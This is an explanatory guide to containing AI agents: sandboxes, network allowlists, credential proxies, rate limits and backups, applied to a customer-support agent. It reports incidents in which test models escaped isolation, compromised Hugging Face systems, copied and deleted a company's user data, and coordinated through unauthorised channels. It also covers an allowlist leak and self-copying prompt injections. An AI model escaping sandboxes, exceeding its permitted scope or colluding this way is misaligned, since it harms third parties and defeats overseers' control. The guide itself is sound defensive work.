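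CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, from "bounded authority", which limits what the agent may do with that resource. In its example, a gym agent's permissions limited which function it could call, but not whose reservation it could change.

### Files

Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Read-only suits the customer's log file because the support agent needs to read it but not change it. A script could still leak the log's contents if it had a way to send them out.

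The no-delete mode suits a folder where an agent adds reports beside existing documents. It presumably still lets the agent blank out a document, which loses the text just as a deletion would. A folder that holds the only copy of anything therefore also needs a version history that the agent can't change.

A folder limit has to apply to the files the agent actually opens. A shortcut inside a shared folder can lead to a file elsewhere on the computer, so Anthropic advises developers to find out where each shortcut leads before checking whether the path is allowed. Companies can also restrict which folders their staff may share with Cowork.

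Giving the agent a copy makes deletion harmless but does not prevent disclosure. Leaving out data the agent doesn't need protects better against that. The support agent may need one customer's log but not the folder with everyone's logs, and it can often reproduce a bug with an invented customer record. Anthropic similarly advises companies to use fake data when they first run outside tools that Anthropic has not reviewed.

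### Network access

Egress is network traffic that leaves a sandbox. If a sandbox allows none, a script inside can still read a secret but cannot send it out itself. The safest default is to block all egress and then open only the connections a job needs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists this default among the changes the company made to its own computing clusters.

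Many jobs need some network access. For example, the support agent's scripts may have to download software packages. The usual solution is an allowlist of the only destinations the sandbox may contact, and a proxy outside the code's control enforces it.

An allowlist is weaker than it looks because one web address usually serves many functions and many customers. If a company approves a file-storage service so its agent can download a test file, the agent can probably also upload files there, including to someone else's account. Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a grant of capability covering every function that code can reach at that address.

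Anthropic learned from Claude Cowork that files can leak through an allowed address. Cowork needs Anthropic's own API to work, so the API's address was on the allowlist. Outsiders then reported a case in which files from a user's shared folder went through that address to an Anthropic account that an attacker controlled. The virtual machine's isolation had not failed, and the proxy had correctly found the destination on the allowlist, but nothing checked whose account would receive the files.

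Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that inspects traffic to its API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token. Requests made with anyone else's key now fail, even though the API's address is still on the allowlist. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the guest's kernel and would survive code taking full control of the virtual machine. A proxy inside the machine is presumably easier to tamper with than those two.

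A company reviewing its allowlist can check whether the service at each address stores data, sends messages or fetches other pages on request, and which accounts it accepts. Data could leak through any of these functions. These checks are worth doing beforehand because such leaks are hard to find later. Anthropic points out that when planted text has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

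### Credentials

The support agent's code sometimes has to use a service that requires a password. A credential proxy lets the code do so without holding the password, so a manipulated script cannot leak it. The script sends its request without the password to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. The proxy identifies the session and checks whether the session may make that request. If so, the proxy adds the password, forwards the request and returns only the answer.

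The proxy prevents theft of the credential but not misuse. If it adds a database password with full privileges to any request from the sandbox, a script can delete the customer table without knowing the password. The proxy therefore has to check the operation as well as the destination, or the credential has to have narrow permissions.

A narrow credential limits what the agent can do and which records it can access. Anthropic observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production. Read access needs limits too. If a support agent's token lets it read all customer records, instructions planted in one customer's bug report could make it extract another customer's details. Restricting the token to the records of the customer who reported the bug would prevent this.

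CoSAI wants every action tied to a particular person, operation, resource and condition, and wants authority to narrow each time one agent hands work to another. If the support agent asks a second agent to analyse a log, the second agent should get access only to that log. In *17,600 Actions*, Docker, which sells sandboxes, similarly recommends limiting credentials to the target operation.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. But a short lifetime does little to limit damage by the agent itself, which holds the token while it is valid and can delete a table in a second. If a company can either restrict its tokens' permissions or shorten their lifetime, it should usually restrict the permissions first.

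### Limits on rate and spending

Some harmful actions, such as sending a mistaken email or renting a server, are tolerable once but disastrous if repeated ten thousand times. Limiting how many times an agent can take them caps the damage even when every other check fails.

The token bucket that Firecracker uses to limit disk traffic can also limit email. It caps the total sent at the size of the bucket plus whatever refills before the agent is stopped. Suppose a manipulated support agent can send five emails a second, and the company takes two and a half hours to stop it. Without a limit, it can send 45,000 emails. With a bucket of 20 that refills at ten an hour, it can send 45. If the company could stop the agent in 35 seconds, the totals would be 175 without the limit and 20 with it. A rate limit therefore matters most when the response is slow, and companies rarely know in advance how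 quickly they will respond.

The limit has to cover the whole company as well as each session. If an attacker files a thousand bug reports and each opens a session with its own bucket of 20, the agents can send 20,000 emails at once.

Limiting the number of actions also doesn't help when a single action does the harm. One email can carry the entire customer list, and one payment can empty an account. The company needs separate limits on attachment size, records per query, and the value of each payment.

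A spending limit works best when it is set in the cloud provider's billing system or on the payment card, where the agent can't raise it unless its credentials allow that. If the agent's own script enforces the limit, a manipulated agent can change the script.

### What outlasts a session

A fresh sandbox for each bug report removes any file the previous report caused the agent to create, but it doesn't clean anything stored elsewhere. Anthropic warns that agents increasingly carry material from one session to the next, including saved memories, standing instructions, shared folders and the records of long-running jobs. If planted text reaches any of these, the agent loads it again every time it starts.

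For the support agent, the simplest rule is that nothing a session writes should reach the next session by default. If the agent keeps notes about known bugs, it should propose additions for an engineer to review, and the sandbox should have read-only access to the notes.

Backups limit the damage from a deletion. If the company makes one every hour, it loses at most an hour of changes, plus whatever business it misses while restoring the data. It needs to keep the backups in a separate account that the agent's credentials cannot open, and to keep them long enough for someone to notice the loss. The company should also practise restoring them, because an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete.

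Restoring a backup can recover deleted files, but it can't take a stolen customer list back from an attacker. Where good backups exist, limits on what an agent can read and on its outbound network access therefore deserve more effort than limits on deletion.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in supposedly isolated tests reached the internet through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

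OpenAI drew the lesson that blocking a direct connection is not enough if code can reach a shared service that has one. In terms of the definition above, the internet was missing from *R*₀ but present a few rounds later. OpenAI's technical report sets out several changes:

- High-risk code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two independent layers of control restrict its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so that a single failure doesn't open the way out.
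- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that such code can still reach. It has also stopped giving new research workloads a shared login for the service involved.
- Further controls stop a workload from altering its own network limits.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

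These repairs were not completely effective. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that another agent reached the internet from a training sandbox in September and ran for two and a half hours. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed.

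By October, OpenAI had built offline training environments and had its strongest models attack their boundaries. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In November, the company said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem. Work also halts automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

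Anthropic has now described four incidents, one more than it reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one case, a model copied a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended.

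The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now follows new rules when testing models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and asks partners who test such models to do the same. Under these rules, the sandbox has no internet access by default and connects only to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside it. Testers verify this configuration before every evaluation, and a monitor watches each run in real time and ends it if the model exceeds its permitted scope.

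Anyone who runs an agent should confirm that its task has a solution, because agents often look for a way around an impossible task. They should also write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A claim can turn out to be false, and Anthropic thinks the false claim in these tests may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real.

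### How far the lessons carry over

Trouble was more likely in these tests than in ordinary work because the tasks required the models to break into computers, the companies had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and testers ran the evaluations many thousands of times. Anthropic's new rules for partners do not apply to customers who use models with their safeguards in place.

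The safeguards appear to make a large difference. When OpenAI repeated its evaluation with the harness and standing instructions that customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it tested, and that auto mode would have blocked two of them. The company considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

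Better evidence about ordinary tasks comes from Siren, an Anthropic test in which models do routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes and something outside the sandbox would help with the task. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, report that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misused what they found far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. The measures the paper discusses include describing the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses.

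Even the best reduction, applied to a rate of one third, would leave about one case in 75. This shows that a model can cross a weak boundary during routine work, with no attacker and no request to hack anything. The figure does not estimate the rate in a normal deployment, where the sandbox may have no such weakness and there may be nothing tempting beyond it.

A company can therefore learn very little about its own agents from the failure rates in the July tests, but the design lessons apply almost unchanged. A network setting left open, or a shared service with wider access than the sandbox it serves, gives any model the same reach, whether or not it has safeguards.

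In OpenAI's evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. This finding probably applies to a support agent too, since it will also meet bugs it can't reproduce. It should have an easy way to report that and stop, or it may start looking for the answer in places it shouldn't access.

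### Whether a sandbox is enough

The incidents set off a dispute about whether sandboxing can contain capable agents at all. Critics make two arguments, one about how well a sandbox isolates an agent and the other about what the agent can still do with the access the sandbox allows.

In early September, Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoted the security firm Trail of Bits, which had asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model specialised in cybersecurity, to escape from a virtual machine. The firm concluded that an "off-the-shelf VM is not enough", because a standard virtual machine offers too much to attack and even harmless features such as a display add to the risk. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* argues that containers are not enough either, because kernel flaws undermine them and agents are already good at chaining several flaws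 together.

This is strong evidence against relying on an ordinary virtual machine alone to contain a model trained to hack. It bears less directly on Firecracker, whose designers left out displays and most other devices to make escape harder. A small design doesn't rule out escape, though, since OpenAI's own testing found escapes even from virtual machines it had hardened. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources, but it did find that models had made use of configuration mistakes.

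In *The AI escape is a red herring*, Whiteley (2026) argues that the real problem is telling a good sandbox from a bad one. Anthropic's incidents support this view. The partner's environment was supposed to be offline, and everyone involved apparently believed it was. A brief connection test before each run would have been more useful than a stronger virtual machine.

The argument about openings is harder to answer with better engineering. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), a post by a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, mainly assesses other people's arguments. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes had left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did. Email, chat and shared documents could also carry such instructions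 between personal agents. Green thinks these are the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one machine to the next. OpenAI has shown that models will pass on prompt injections that copy themselves, although Green had not seen one in the wild.

If planted text leads the support agent to include the same text in an email, and the customer's own agent reads that email, the instructions have moved from one company to another even though neither sandbox has a flaw. Under each company's allowlist, the exchange would look like ordinary mail. Anthropic describes a similar danger within a single system, where one agent may trust another agent's summary more than the web page it summarizes.

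Part of the disagreement is about what "sandbox" means. Isolating the running code is not enough for an agent that holds valuable credentials, but a sandbox that also limits files, network access and credentials can be enough for some jobs. For example, an agent that compiles public code offline, with no secrets in the sandbox and a person checking the result, can do very little harm unless it escapes the sandbox.

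The support agent can't work that way because it has to read strangers' text and write to them. Its network rules must allow some outgoing messages, but they can't distinguish a helpful reply from a leak to the same address. A person, an automated reviewer or the model itself has to judge the content. OpenAI reached a similar position for its research models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that isolated environments alone could not contain the most capable ones, and that the company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

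None of this makes the sandbox optional, as Anthropic's exercise with the tricked employee showed.

### The support agent under four set-ups

The value of each limit is easiest to see by giving the same manipulated support agent four different set-ups.

With no limits, the agent's scripts run under an engineer's account on a machine with full internet access. The harness runs every tool call, the email tool accepts any address, and the database tool uses a password that lets it read and delete everything, including the backups.

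With a gate only, the agent has the same access, but the harness holds emails and recognisable deletions until a person approves them.

If a sandbox is the only safeguard, the scripts run in a new micro-VM for each bug report that has a copy of the relevant code but no passwords or internet access. The database and email tools run outside the sandbox, in the harness, so they keep their broad access and nobody approves their calls.

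The last set-up combines the sandbox and the gate with narrow credentials. The database tool can only read the record of the customer who reported the bug. The email tool can send messages only to the address on that customer's account, and a person approves each message after seeing its full text and attachments. The backups are in a separate account.

| Set-up | What the agent could delete | What it could disclose | What it could send |
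|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | The customer database, its backups and every file the engineer can change | All customer records, and any code or password the engineer can read | Any message to anyone |
| Gate only | The same, if a reviewer approves or a script avoids the gate | The same, through a script's own internet connection or an approved email | Any message a reviewer approves, and possibly others sent directly by scripts |
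| Sandbox only | The customer database and its backups, through the database tool | All customer records and the code in the sandbox, by email | Any message to anyone |
| Both, with narrow credentials | Only the temporary files in the sandbox | One customer's record and the code in the sandbox, to that customer, in an approved email | Approved messages to that customer |

The table is accurate only if the isolation holds. A flaw in the micro-VM or its configuration would let the agent reach more than the last two rows show.

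The sandbox-only row looks surprisingly bad because the most dangerous tools run outside the sandbox. The sandbox protects the engineer's files and the passwords stored with them, but the customer table is as exposed as before. A company has this set-up if it buys a good micro-VM product but leaves its database tool unchanged.

With only an approval gate, safety depends on the person who answers, and people approve many dangerous requests. One mistaken approval can lead to the loss of the whole database. Under the combined set-up, the worst result of the same mistake is that one customer receives something they should not.

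That remaining risk is real if the customer is the attacker. The record is the customer's own, but the code in the sandbox belongs to the company, and an attachment described as a test result could contain some of that code. The company can copy only the part of the program affected by the bug into the sandbox, and it can have the harness flag any attachment that contains source code so that the reviewer knows to check for it.

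Companies rarely make all these changes at once. Narrowing the database credential is probably the best place to start, because it protects the customer table whether or not a reviewer is paying attention. This protection works only if the files the scripts can read don't contain a password with broader access, so the company should search those files on the same day.
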